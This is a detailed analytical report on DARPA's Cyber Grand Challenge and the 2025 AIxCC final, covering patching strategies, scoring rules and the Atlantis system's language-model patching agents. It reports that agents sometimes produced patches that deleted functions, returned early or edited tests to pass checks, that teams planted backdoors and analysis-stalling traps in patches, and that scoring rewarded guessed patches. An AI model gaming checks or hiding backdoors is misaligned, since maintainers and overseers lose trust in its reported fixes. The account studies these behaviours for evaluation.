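Mechanical Phish hardened every program in the same general way, without using its information about each program's particular flaws (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, *Mechanical Phish*, 2018). Team Shellphish had also planned targeted patches but lacked the people to finish them. The team also worried that targeted patches would mean patching the same service repeatedly, with downtime each time.

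One of the protections guarded return addresses, which tell a program where to continue when a function ends. In the nickname program, a long nickname could overwrite a return address and send the program wherever the attacker chose. Mechanical Phish's patch scrambled each return address with a random number and unscrambled it just before use, so unscrambling an attacker's address produced a meaningless one. The program would still copy the long nickname and probably crash, but rivals scored no points in the final for a crash alone.

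Protections like this slow a program down. To compensate, Mechanical Phish removed wasteful instructions, which were common because DARPA had compiled most of the programs without the usual optimizations. The team says its patches often did not reduce overall performance. Price and colleagues found that many teams' patched programs used less memory or processor time than the originals, partly because DARPA had padded each program with an unneeded file that the systems could remove. They concluded that on programs this small, performance penalties could not force teams to fix the flaw itself.

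Mechanical Phish built up to three versions of each patch. The first left the original code in place and added jumps to the new code, which was slow but the least likely to break anything. For the second, the system took the whole program apart and reassembled it with the protections included, which made it faster but riskier. The third added optimizations to the reassembled program, making it the fastest and the most likely to be broken. Mechanical Phish installed the fastest version that passed its test, so it favored the riskiest version.

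The system tested patches very lightly, sending the patched program a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or some blank lines, and checking that it did not crash. A patch that wrongly limited nicknames to 32 bytes would almost certainly have passed. The team had dropped fuller testing because fewer than 2% of its patches had broken earlier contest programs or cut their performance scores below about 85%. The team's own speed measurements were also unreliable, differing from DARPA's by around 10%, so it relied on the feedback DARPA sent once a patch was running.

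In the final, Mechanical Phish withdrew 17 of its 78 patches (22%), 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. That was more than ten times the rate the team expected. The rate in practice runs was probably low partly because the team had developed its patching tool on many of the same programs. Trail of Bits had a higher rate in the qualifier, two in five, but it counted any loss of function, while Mechanical Phish withdrew only patches that did serious damage.

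### Why it patched nearly everything

The team knew it would be better to patch a service only after a rival had exploited it, but it could not reliably detect exploits. DARPA reported crashes, but these might have other causes, and the recorded traffic was difficult to replay. The serious options left were to patch everything or to patch a service only after Mechanical Phish had found an attack on it, on the theory that rivals would soon have one too. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, a few hours before the start the team chose to patch everything.

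Shellphish, the team that built Mechanical Phish, had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, because the systems had crashed about that share of the programs in the qualifier. But exploits were much harder to produce than crashes. Mechanical Phish found apparently exploitable crashes in over 40 programs and produced working exploits for only 15, partly because of its own bugs.

Auto (2017), in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, quotes figures from Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, on the 20 services (24%) that rivals exploited. In at least 5, the systems found flaws the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were overflows of the stack, the region of memory that holds return addresses. Eagle counted only one legitimate success against the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data.

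### The collapse in rounds 40 to 42

Mechanical Phish normally patched a service in its second round of play, or one round later if it had an attack ready to launch first. It then monitored DARPA's feedback. If availability fell below a set threshold, the system restored the original program and never patched that service again.

This rule failed badly in the middle of the game. Mechanical Phish scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points in rounds 40, 41 and 42, while its rivals mostly scored between 2,600 and 2,900. Team Shellphish traces the drop to a patch from round 39, after which all the system's other patched services slowed drastically. The system responded by withdrawing the patches from those services, which took each one offline for another round and then left it unprotected.

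The team listed this among the contest's scoring problems, as "cross-talk" between the measurements of different services. Price and colleagues, describing an unnamed team that is almost certainly Shellphish, attribute it to a real slowdown that the team caused. In their account, one service used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same host, and the system then withdrew patches that had nothing wrong with them.

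The rule was applied to each service separately, so it could not take into account that many unrelated patches had apparently failed just after a new one went in. This was the most informative clue, and an engineer would probably have suspected the new patch first. Over the three rounds, Mechanical Phish scored about 4,900 points fewer than the idle system. That is more than the 4,048 points by which it finished behind that system, according to the first of the two estimates in the previous section.

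### What it would have scored with fewer patches

Team Shellphish recalculated its score under two other patching policies. For the first, never patching, the team assumed that once an attack had succeeded against any team, it would also have succeeded against Mechanical Phish in that round and in every later round that the service remained in play. For the second, patching a service only after launching an attack on it, the team reused the feedback that the real patches had received.

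| Policy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything (actual) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |

The team estimated that it lost $250,000 in prize money by patching at all and $1.25 million by not patching selectively. It lost around 17,000 points to downtime after submitting patches, partly because a timing bug made the system submit several patches for the same service. Never patching would have gained it an estimated 12,613 points, but about 4,900 of those come from the three bad rounds, so the estimate reflects a faulty withdrawal rule as well as too much patching.

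The estimates hold the rivals' scores fixed, although a less protected Mechanical Phish would have been easier to attack. Each extra success against it would have earned Mayhem about 33 points on an otherwise secure service. Mayhem would have needed 44 more such successes to keep first place, and it had only 187 against all six rivals combined. This weakens the claim that Mechanical Phish would have finished first but does not refute it.

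There is also independent evidence that patching could lose points. In the lecture *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson, who worked on the runner-up Xandra, estimated how many points each system's defenses had gained or lost. The table lists those estimates alongside Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks.

| System | Services it exploited | Own services exploited | Own service-rounds exploited | Net points from defense |
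|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 11 | 16 | 160 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 4 | 14 | 61 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 15 | 12 | 68 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 6 | 15 | 87 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 9 | 16 | 104 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 2 | 18 | 189 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 6 | 17 | 127 | −24,690 |

Five of the seven systems would have done better without their defenses. Mechanical Phish's defenses lost it a net 12,146 points, very close to Team Shellphish's own estimate. They gained 13,162 points on services that somebody exploited, second only to Xandra's 15,071, but lost 25,308 on services that nobody exploited. Davidson ranks Mayhem, the winner, sixth in both security and offense, and first only in availability.

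Small differences in DARPA's measurements could also have changed the lower places. In the first round of each service, before anyone could have patched it, Mechanical Phish's availability averaged 0.982 and the best-placed system's averaged 0.999, although both were running the same programs. If that gap lasted all game, swapping the two systems' averages would have moved their scores by more than the 2.9% between second and third place.

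### Traps inside the patches

DARPA let rivals download each patched program to discourage patches that worked only because nobody could see them, and to give rivals a chance to find flaws that a patch had introduced. A rival could also install the patch as its own.

To prevent copying, Mechanical Phish put a back door (a hidden way in) in every patch it installed. Any rival that reused the patch would have given Mechanical Phish an easy attack. In interviews after the event, Price and colleagues learned that several teams had done the same, but no system reused a patch containing a back door. Functionality tests would not normally reveal a back door, since the program behaves as before for anyone who lacks the key.

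The organizers also found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident, even though DARPA had made every patch public. One reason is that a patch could disrupt the tools used to study it. Mechanical Phish added code that ran normally on the contest machines but could stall or mislead common analysis tools, and some of it froze the organizers' live display. Because the team expected similar traps from others, it ran only a quick analysis on their patches, and it knew of no team that risked a deeper one.

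Rubeus, built by a team from the defense company Raytheon, used a decoy. *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018) describes how one team added an obvious flaw to most of its patched services. A rival studying the patch on its own equipment could easily reach the flaw, but nobody could reach it on the contest machines. *CGC Wrapup Video* (Wiens, 2017) identifies the team as Rubeus and reports that rivals repeatedly gave up working attacks to go after the decoy. Rubeus then earned the points for a secure service while the real flaw was still there.

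So a patch could score as a successful defense without repairing anything. But Thompson found an apparent error in the code that decided when to expose the decoy, and the error crashed Rubeus's own services many times. By Davidson's estimate, Rubeus's defenses gained only 473 points on services that somebody exploited, so the decoy can't have been worth much overall.

### Endless loops and unused filters

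One team's attacks first earned their points and then sent the rival's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow the other services on the same host. DARPA had limited each system to 10 attacks per round on each rival service to prevent traffic flooding, but the limit did not cover this tactic. Price and colleagues did not measure whether the loops lowered anyone's score, but they thought the tactic had merit because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by accident. The victim would have had trouble finding the cause, since the slowdown could show up in services that nobody had attacked. An opponent could therefore have deliberately caused a withdrawal rule like Mechanical Phish's to remove good patches.

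Only two of the seven systems filtered the network traffic to their services. DARPA penalized filters according to the total time a service took to respond, and teams could not estimate the penalty beforehand. A filter on one service could also slow others, and installing one caused a round of downtime. The organizers measured response time because they expected teams to shift too much work onto the filters, and the penalty discouraged filtering almost entirely.

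The few filters that appeared were simple and cut off connections whose data seemed to refer to the protected page of memory. A message in the mailing-list thread *DARPA CGC Recap* describes a filter that stopped a real attack, and says the whole exchange took less time than very good human attackers would have needed to find the flaw.

### What people wrote and what the machines worked out

People devised all of these tactics beforehand. Shellphish's engineers wrote the protections, the back door and the traps, ranked the three versions of each patch, and set the threshold for withdrawal. They also had Mechanical Phish leave return addresses unprotected in any function called by more than five others, because they assumed that such a function was a standard utility and unlikely to contain a bug. There is no sign that any system invented a deception of its own.

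As with Mayhem, the machine's role was to apply these methods to unfamiliar programs. Mechanical Phish found inputs that crashed a program, calculated how to turn some of the crashes into exploits, and identified where it could insert code. It had to determine which parts of memory an attacker controlled at the time of a crash, but not why the program crashed.

Some of the strangest behavior came from mistakes in the instructions. One system kept patches that had reduced a service's availability to zero, apparently because its engineers had at the last minute removed the code that responded to such feedback. Another made random guesses at the secret data when it had no working attack. One guess was right, but at least twice it replaced a successful attack with guesses that failed.

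Shellphish also qualified for the human contest at DEF CON, where Mechanical Phish worked alongside its players. The system used the players' interactions with a program as starting points for its own search, which let it reach parts of the program it had not reached alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that, with this help, it found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities.

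## The 2025 final: what was found, what was repaired and what was rewarded

In 2016, teams lost points when a bad patch damaged a running service. AIxCC had no running services, so DARPA had to write a penalty for bad patches into its scoring rules, and it set that penalty very low.

The organizers released the 48 scored challenges in seven batches over about 143 hours. A system had 12 hours to search a whole project and 6 hours to examine a proposed change. Each of the seven teams could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. Submissions made after a system exceeded either limit did not count. Zhang and colleagues report that five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their language model budget.

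### Four kinds of submission

| Submission | What the system provided | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A source code change that removes the flaw | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a warning from the organizers is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement that a proof, a patch or a warning concern the same flaw | Up to 7 |

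The first three kinds lost value steadily, so a submission at the deadline earned half as much as an immediate one. The warnings imitated the output of automatic code checkers, which often raise false alarms. The organizers sent 13 warnings, of which 5 were wrong. A bundle that paired a proof with the right patch earned a bonus of half their combined points, plus up to 3 more if it also identified the matching warning. An incorrect bundle lost points.

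A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof because it solves the maintainer's problem, while a proof only demonstrates it. Systems could also earn points for patching a flaw they had not proved. The 2024 semifinal had not allowed this, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery.

### How DARPA judged a patch

The grading software tested each patch separately. The patched program had to build, pass the functionality tests and withstand every known proof of the flaw, including those from rival teams. If any proof still crashed the program, the patch earned nothing for that flaw.

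Trail of Bits argued in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rule pushed teams to repair the underlying flaw instead of filtering out one bad input. The company noted in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that the rule also let a team's proofs lower a competitor's accuracy. But the check depended on how many proofs existed. If only one system could trigger a flaw, the only proofs were that system's and the organizers', so the check was probably weakest for the flaws that were hardest to reach.

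When several of a system's patches fixed overlapping sets of flaws, the organizers credited the smallest group of patches that together fixed all of those flaws, and preferred narrow patches to broad ones. They counted the remaining patches as inaccurate, even those that worked.

A patch that built but failed the functionality tests earned nothing, although it did not count as inaccurate. DARPA reasoned that programmers normally revise a patch after a test fails, and that some systems had no way to run the tests. This is sensible, but the contest's accuracy figures therefore leave out the patches that most obviously broke the software. They can't be compared directly with the result for the 2015 Trail of Bits entry, in which two in five repairs damaged a program.

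### The totals and the correction

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final's official results, and DARPA (2024) gives those of the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Projects | 5 | 24 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
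| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Early reports give lower percentages because they used a higher count of planted flaws. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the award ceremony, lists 70 planted flaws, of which the systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organizers later reviewed the list and reduced it to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%.

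The teams' systems patched 68% of all the planted vulnerabilities and 80% of the ones they found. DARPA's corrected announcement still misleadingly gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the teams patched.

The share of found flaws that the systems patched rose only from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final, while the share of flaws they found more than doubled. Most of the gain in repair therefore came from finding more flaws. The comparison is loose because the two rounds used different projects and rules. The semifinal's five projects included the Linux kernel, which the final left out.

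Both sets of totals also combine the results of every system, as DARPA's figure of 590 fixed flaws did in 2015. No single system in 2025 repaired 68% of the planted flaws. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the runner-up, Buttercup, found 28 flaws and patched 19. Even if all 19 were planted, Buttercup patched only 30% of the planted flaws. An organization that ran only one of the seven systems should expect results closer to Buttercup's than to the combined figure.

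### What $152 bought

DARPA put the average cost per "competition task" at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost of one success of any kind, including a bare proof or a correct verdict on a warning, which is much less than finding and fixing a flaw.

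The denominator seems very high even on that definition. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, and dividing that by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. But at most about 725 scoring submissions could have produced the points on the scoreboard, even if every proof and patch had earned its minimum. The rest were presumably repeats that earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that one system, Lacrosse, sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw after its central computer ran out of memory.

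The cost per repaired flaw is more useful. Trail of Bits spent about $40,000 to patch 19 flaws, or roughly $2,100 each. All seven teams together spent $359,000 and repaired 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, or about $6,600 per flaw, although that includes the cost of several systems repairing the same flaw. These amounts still compare well with many bounties, which usually pay only for a report. They exclude the cost of building the systems and checking their patches.

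The 45-minute average covers only the patches that the systems produced, so the 20 planted flaws that no system patched do not raise it.

### How hard the planted flaws were

As described earlier, ordinary fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. To study repair, Zhang and colleagues tested two existing coding agents, one of them a component of the winning system. Working from crash reports under laboratory conditions, the agents correctly repaired 31 and 33 flaws, which together covered 36 different flaws. Most were textbook cases, such as a missing length check, where the crash report made the repair almost obvious.

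The seven systems together repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, but failed to repair 9 that at least one agent could. Zhang and colleagues attribute those 9 failures mostly to practical problems rather than a lack of ability. Some systems never produced the proof they needed to start work, and others crashed or ran out of time. Wireshark, a network analyzer, took so long to build that Atlantis used most of its 30-minute limit for a flaw before it could finish a patch.

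In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), the lead developer of the download tool curl calls the flaws planted in that project "rather straight forward" and says future contests should be harder. One planted change copied a web server's response header into a 64-byte space without checking its length, almost the same error as the nickname flaw. Three others were nearly identical errors in made-up network protocols, one named "totallyfineprotocl". The developer had not looked closely at the other projects and acknowledged that their flaws might be harder.

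The contest results complicate this judgment. All seven systems and the fuzzing baseline missed two of those three near-identical errors. An expert reading the code could see the error at once, but an input had to pass through encryption or other scrambling before it could trigger the error. According to Zhang and colleagues, language models kept making mistakes in those calculations. Fuzzing also missed the header overflow, though at least one of the competing systems found it. The fact that a flaw can be easy to recognize but very hard to prove is an argument for letting systems submit patches without proofs, although nobody can then confirm such a patch by checking that it stops a crash.

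The developer had also heard that the organizers meant to reinsert old, publicly documented flaws, and wondered why they had not done so in curl. Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on past ones, because language models might have seen the originals and their fixes during training. This is probably why curl did not contain reinserted flaws. Some challenges were also deliberately easy. The five flaws in the privacy tool shadowsocks-libev, for example, repeated one error in different places to test whether systems could tell them apart and patch them efficiently.

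### Eighteen real flaws, or 25

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, of which 6 were in C code and 12 in Java. The systems had patched 11, all in Java, including 3 for which they had no proof. The maintainers had already found and fixed one of the C flaws independently.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws (10 in C and 15 in Java) across 10 projects, with 12 patched. DARPA had marked its count as provisional while it was still reporting the flaws to maintainers, so the increase probably reflects later analysis of the same results. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's account of how the organizers passed the findings to maintainers, gives a third count of 27 candidate issues reproduced by the security firm Ada Logics.

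The better count of distinct flaws is 25, but fewer of them were dangerous. Under the contest's rules, any crash that a system could trigger through the supplied test programs counted as a vulnerability. Only 2 of the 25 were buffer overflows like the one in the nickname program, and many of the Java flaws only exhausted the program's memory. Maintainers do not always regard such crashes as security problems. Woeste gives the example of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, whose maintainers warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file. Projects had also fixed some of the issues before Ada Logics reproduced them.

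### Why it paid to guess

To discourage careless submissions, DARPA multiplied each team's points on a challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's counted submissions on that challenge that were correct. A team that was right every time kept all its points. At 90% accuracy it lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

Suppose a system immediately submits a proof (2 points), a patch for the same flaw (6) and a bundle that pairs them (4). All three are correct, so it has 12 points. It now has a possible patch for a second flaw but thinks the patch has only a 30% chance of being right. If the patch is right, the total rises to 18. If it is wrong, three of the four submissions are correct, and the total falls to

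12 × (1 − 0.25⁴) ≈ 11.95

On average, the system ends up with

0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 11.95 ≈ 13.8

So submitting a patch that will probably fail gains almost 2 points on average. The system would break even on a patch with less than a 1% chance of being right, because a right patch gains 6 points and a wrong one loses only 0.05.

The penalty for each further mistake grows, but slowly at first. The table shows what happens if the same system sends more wrong patches, with and without a correct patch for the second flaw.

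| Wrong patches sent | Score without the second correct patch | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 11.95 | 17.97 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 9.3 |

A system that submitted ten wrong patches before a right one would still outscore a system that had not attempted the second flaw. A system with no points on a challenge lost nothing by submitting wrong patches.

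DARPA, however, wrote in its guide that the multiplier should cancel out any points gained from inaccurate submissions and discourage brute force. Zhang and colleagues describe the same formula as a compromise that penalized spam but tolerated enough error to encourage experiments. That is a reasonable choice for a research contest, but it means that whether a system submitted doubtful patches in AIxCC is weak evidence of how its builders would configure it for real use.

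The scoreboard shows that the penalty was mild in practice. The points and accuracy come from Carney's slides, and the spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team and system | Score | Correct submissions | Points lost to the multiplier | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 | $39,600 |
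| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | 89% | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 43% | 1.1 | $7,800 |

More than half of Theori's counted submissions were wrong, yet the multiplier reduced its score by only about 7%. Without that reduction, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. It is unclear whether more caution would have helped, since some of its correct submissions may also have been gambles.

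The scores also depended heavily on whether a system kept working. BugBuster earned 70 points for finding flaws, second only to Atlantis with 80, but 14 for patches. Its team blamed a bug in the code that submitted the patches, so the low score may not mean that the patches themselves were bad.

Wrong patches affect a maintainer very differently from a contestant. The maintainer has to read every one, and earlier correct patches do not make that any quicker. If 30% of a system's patches are correct, the maintainer reads more than three for each correct one. At the contest's break-even point in the example, the maintainer would read about 130 for each correct one. A wrong patch that gets through review may break a feature, or leave the flaw in place while everyone believes it is fixed.

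Maintainers already receive more reports than they can easily check. Curl's developer recalled getting more than 600 potential issues from one commercial tool, and suspected that the contestants' main difficulty had also been picking out the genuine flaws from so many findings. Before the organizers passed on the real flaws from the final, they had Ada Logics reproduce each one. Woeste explains that they wanted to set their reports apart from the low-quality ones that plague open-source projects.

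## Atlantis, the 2025 winner

A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH, built Atlantis. Taesoo Kim, a professor on the team, said in a Georgia Tech announcement (2025) that they had started out as "AI skeptics". They kept the older methods of finding flaws, added language models to them, and had several independent programs attempt the same job where possible.

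### From a crash to a patch

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the part of Atlantis that repaired flaws, gives an example from the final. It involves shadowsocks-libev, the privacy tool in which the organizers had planted one error in five places. The tool reads JSON, a common text format for data, and must recognize the word "true". When the code reached a "t", it checked that at least three characters remained, including the "t", although "true" has four. If the input ended in "tru", the program read one character past the end.

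Atlantis ran a separate manager program for each challenge, which built the software, divided up the budget and launched the bug finders. Shadowsocks is written in C, so it got two bug finders, Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Multilang. On Java projects, Atlantis-Java took the place of Atlantis-C. Atlantis-C ran three well-known fuzzers side by side and heavily modified the compiled program to track what each input did. Atlantis-Multilang left the build process alone and relied more on language models to produce promising inputs. The team deliberately made the designs different so that a project that broke one bug finder would probably not break the other. In the team's technical report, which relies on incomplete logs, Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis-Multilang with 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the organizers' automatic check.

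The manager ran each new proof in a copy of the organizers' environment to confirm the crash. For challenges that concerned a proposed change, it also checked that the input did not crash the version before the change. It then compared the stack trace, which lists the functions running at the moment of the crash, with those of earlier proofs. If the proof looked new, the manager submitted it and requested a patch.

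A patching agent started from the crash report and the source code. Martian, which probably wrote the shadowsocks patch, worked in two stages. In the first, a language model searched for the root cause with tools that could look up a definition, search for text or open a file. It had to name the faulty function and propose a plan for fixing it. A second agent, which received the plan but not the full record of the search, then edited the function.

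The shadowsocks patch changed the 3 to a 4. It also corrected the same mistake in the code for "false" and "null", although Atlantis had no proof of either flaw. The patch therefore repaired three planted flaws.

Atlantis checked each patch at two levels. The agent rebuilt the program, reran the proof and, where possible, ran the project's own tests. A central program then repeated the build and the proof with the organizers' scripts, because the agents took shortcuts to save time. It rejected patches that changed anything except source code, or that changed the small test program that delivered the input. Before submitting a patch, Atlantis also tested it against all the proofs it had, but it did not have access to its rivals' proofs, which DARPA used in the final grading.

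### Eight agents and a race

Team Atlanta first tried to build a single agent to patch every kind of flaw, but it became complex and brittle. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes the replacement, an ensemble of eight agents, including two existing open-source tools. Two of the eight ran in two versions with different language models, which made ten in all.

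Four machines worked on a flaw in parallel, each running its agents one after another. Atlantis submitted the first patch that passed the automatic checks and stopped work on the flaw. The team considered having a language model choose among several patches, but decided against it because one unresponsive agent could have held up the whole system and because patches lost value with time.

The danger of this rule is that the fastest patch may not be the best. During development, some agents quickly produced patches that deleted a function or made it return early, and these often passed when a project had few tests. The team therefore put the agents least likely to do this first in each machine's queue. It also instructed the agents not to remove features, edit tests or suppress errors too broadly. Agents that used the same company's models generally shared a machine, so they took turns and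 were less likely to exceed the company's usage limits.

The agents differed in how they approached a repair. The team designed Vincent, for example, after the other agents repeatedly failed to fix a flaw in the web server nginx. A request with three "Prefer" headers made the server release the same memory twice. The agents typically cleared the reference to that memory after its release, which addressed the reported crash but let the request continue when nginx should have rejected it. Vincent therefore had its language model write down the rules the program should obey, including how to handle invalid headers, before writing a patch.

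### Fewer patches than proofs

Redundant patches counted as inaccurate, so Atlantis tried to cover all its proofs with as few patches as possible. It ran each new proof against the patches it already had, and if one of them stopped the crash, it treated the proof as a duplicate. Whenever an agent finished a new patch, Atlantis tested it on the proofs still waiting. If the new patch also stopped every proof that an older patch had stopped, Atlantis replaced the older patch with the new one.

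This procedure only approximates the smallest set of patches, because Atlantis added patches for uncovered proofs without recalculating the set. It still saved work, since the patching system attempted repairs for only 47 of the 117 proofs it received in the final.

The method assumes that the earlier patch is correct. A patch that suppresses every error near a program's entry point would also stop proofs of unrelated flaws, and Atlantis would then skip those flaws. Kim and colleagues write in the technical report that the method ensures that no unique flaw is overlooked, but that claim is too strong. There is no sign that Atlantis missed a flaw this way in the final. Wrong patches led it to set aside three proofs, and the team later confirmed by hand that all three were duplicates.

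### What the language models decided

Team Atlanta describes three levels of trust in language models. At the lowest level, a model helped an ordinary tool, for instance by writing inputs for a fuzzer. At the next, it produced guesses, such as a description of the input format. A wrong guess wasted time but could not produce a false result. At the highest level, an agent explored the code on its own and tried to write an input that triggered a flaw.

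Fixed code controlled the steps around them.

| Decision | What made it |
|---|---|
| How to divide the budget, and which agents to run in what order | Rules written by the team |
| Which inputs to try | Fuzzers, other analysis tools and language models |
| Whether a proof was real and new | Fixed tests |
| What caused the crash and how to change the code | Language models |
| Whether a patch was valid | Fixed tests |
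| Which valid patch to submit | Fixed rule (the first to arrive) |
| Whether a later patch should replace it | Fixed tests against the known proofs |

The agents worked within limits too. MultiRetrieval, one of the best agents, let the model choose whether to read more code or write a patch, but it ran every patch through a fixed test and stopped after ten tests. Another agent, Prism, had a language model review each patch before testing, but no model could overrule a failed test.

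Atlantis could write patches without proofs, but the team also decided in advance not to submit them. This gave up some possible points in exchange for accuracy. It also left flaws that Atlantis detected but could not trigger unrepaired, unless a patch for another flaw happened to cover them.

### What the ensemble added

After the contest, Kim, Min and colleagues tested Atlantis's patching system, PatchIsland, on 92 flaws planted by the AIxCC organizers. They supplied a proof of each flaw, so PatchIsland only had to repair it. It produced valid patches for 84, or 91%. The patching components of two other systems, Buttercup and RoboDuck, repaired 57 and 16 flaws, but the paper's text and table conflict on which component got which result. The comparison may understate both components' abilities because the researchers had to separate them from the larger systems they were built for.

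The researchers also gave five of their own agents five attempts each at every flaw.

| Agent | Approach | Flaws repaired, of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | One agent alternates between reading code and testing patches | 84 |
| Prism | Separate groups of agents analyze, patch and evaluate | 84 |
| Vincent | Infers the program's rules before patching | 83 |
| Martian | Locates the fault, then edits one function | 76 |
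| ClaudeLike | Hands searches to a helper that cannot edit files | 72 |
| At least one of the five | | 87 |

Two agents each repaired 84 flaws on their own, as many as the full system. Counted together, all five agents repaired only three more. On this evidence, running one good agent several times is almost as effective as combining five designs. In the full system, the agent with the highest priority produced 91% of the successful patches.

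Having agents with different designs did help with a few unusual flaws. The technical report describes a test on 22 flaws that the team assembled after finishing its agents. MultiRetrieval did best but failed on two. Martian and ClaudeLike, which each succeeded only between 20 and 30 percent of the time overall, both repaired one of the two. Aider, a simple open-source tool meant for interactive use, repaired the other.

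The better argument for an ensemble is that it keeps working when one agent breaks. In the final, Martian sometimes failed because a code-analysis tool it needed did not start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes exceeded the usage limits on its language model. Other agents produced the patches instead. In the team's comparison, running all the agents at once was faster but cost more than running them one at a time, and the team's mixed arrangement fell between the two.

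### How many patches were right

In the final, Atlantis submitted 42 patches that passed its own checks and the functionality tests. The official accuracy figure excludes duplicates, and on that basis Zhang and colleagues report that 31 of 37 patches (84%) were correct. Kim, Min and colleagues later inspected all 42 and also judged 31 correct (74%).

Nearly all the incorrect patches were for flaws the organizers had not planted. Only 4 of the 14 patches for those flaws were correct, compared with 27 of the 28 for planted flaws. One incorrect patch, for a crash in code that converts JSON data, caught the error and returned an empty result but left the faulty parsing in place.

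The researchers attribute the result of 4 in 14 on the unplanned flaws to a lack of functionality tests for them. That is plausible, but these flaws also differed in kind from the planted ones, and some had arisen by accident while the organizers were planting others. In ordinary use, nobody prepares a flaw and its tests in advance, so the 4 in 14 may be closer to what a maintainer would see, though the sample is small.

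One of the four correct patches fixed a zero-day in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. A malformed file could have its pages arranged in a loop, which the library would follow forever while looking up a page's settings. The patch made the library keep track of the pages it had already visited. The project's maintainers later adopted the same patch, apart from one blank line. Kim, Min and colleagues don't know whether the maintainers' version came from Atlantis or someone wrote it independently.

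### Why Atlantis won by so much

Atlantis finished with 392.8 points, about 173 more than the runner-up's 219.4. About 70 points of that lead came from patches, 71 from bundles, and only 27 from finding flaws. The bundle points depended largely on having correct patches to pair with proofs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explains most of the gap between the teams' scores. Atlantis scored in all seven batches of challenges, whereas the second- and third-placed systems scored little after the third and fourth. Its advantage was largest in the later batches, which contained many flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find. The researchers estimate that a system with only parallel fuzzing and a basic repair agent could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. They had only partial logs from the other teams, so nobody knows what those teams' systems would have scored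 without breaking down. Atlantis also spent more than twice as much as the runner-up, although a system that stops working spends less.

Team Atlanta had made reliability its first priority. Atlantis's bug finders shared as little as possible, and a failure on one challenge could not stop work on the others. The team writes in *Atlantis Infrastructure* that it could not have won without the people who built the infrastructure.

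Even so, hours before the deadline, the team found a potentially serious error in one line of code. To keep agents from altering the test programs, the team had told Atlantis not to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. In a last test, the team discovered that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the practice projects, so the rule would have blocked every patch to them. The team fixed the error in time and later found that the final's projects did not have such names.

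### What went wrong

Atlantis produced no results on any challenge from the Java project Apache POI, which contained 7 of the 63 planted flaws. Its logs contain only routine signals that the system was running, so the cause is unclear.

Atlantis found three planted flaws in systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, but a different failure stopped it from repairing any of them. The project contained a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) whose target was missing. When Atlantis tried to check the link's timestamp, the program that coordinated the patching agents failed to start. Having a variety of agents did not help because they all depended on that program.

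Those three account for half of the six planted flaws that Atlantis triggered but did not correctly repair. On the other projects, it produced valid patches for 28 of 30, close to its rate in the later laboratory test.

Atlantis had a 30-minute limit on repairs so that it could work on dozens at once. Wireshark's slow build made Atlantis miss one repair under that limit, but it still repaired 10 of the 11 planted flaws it had triggered there.

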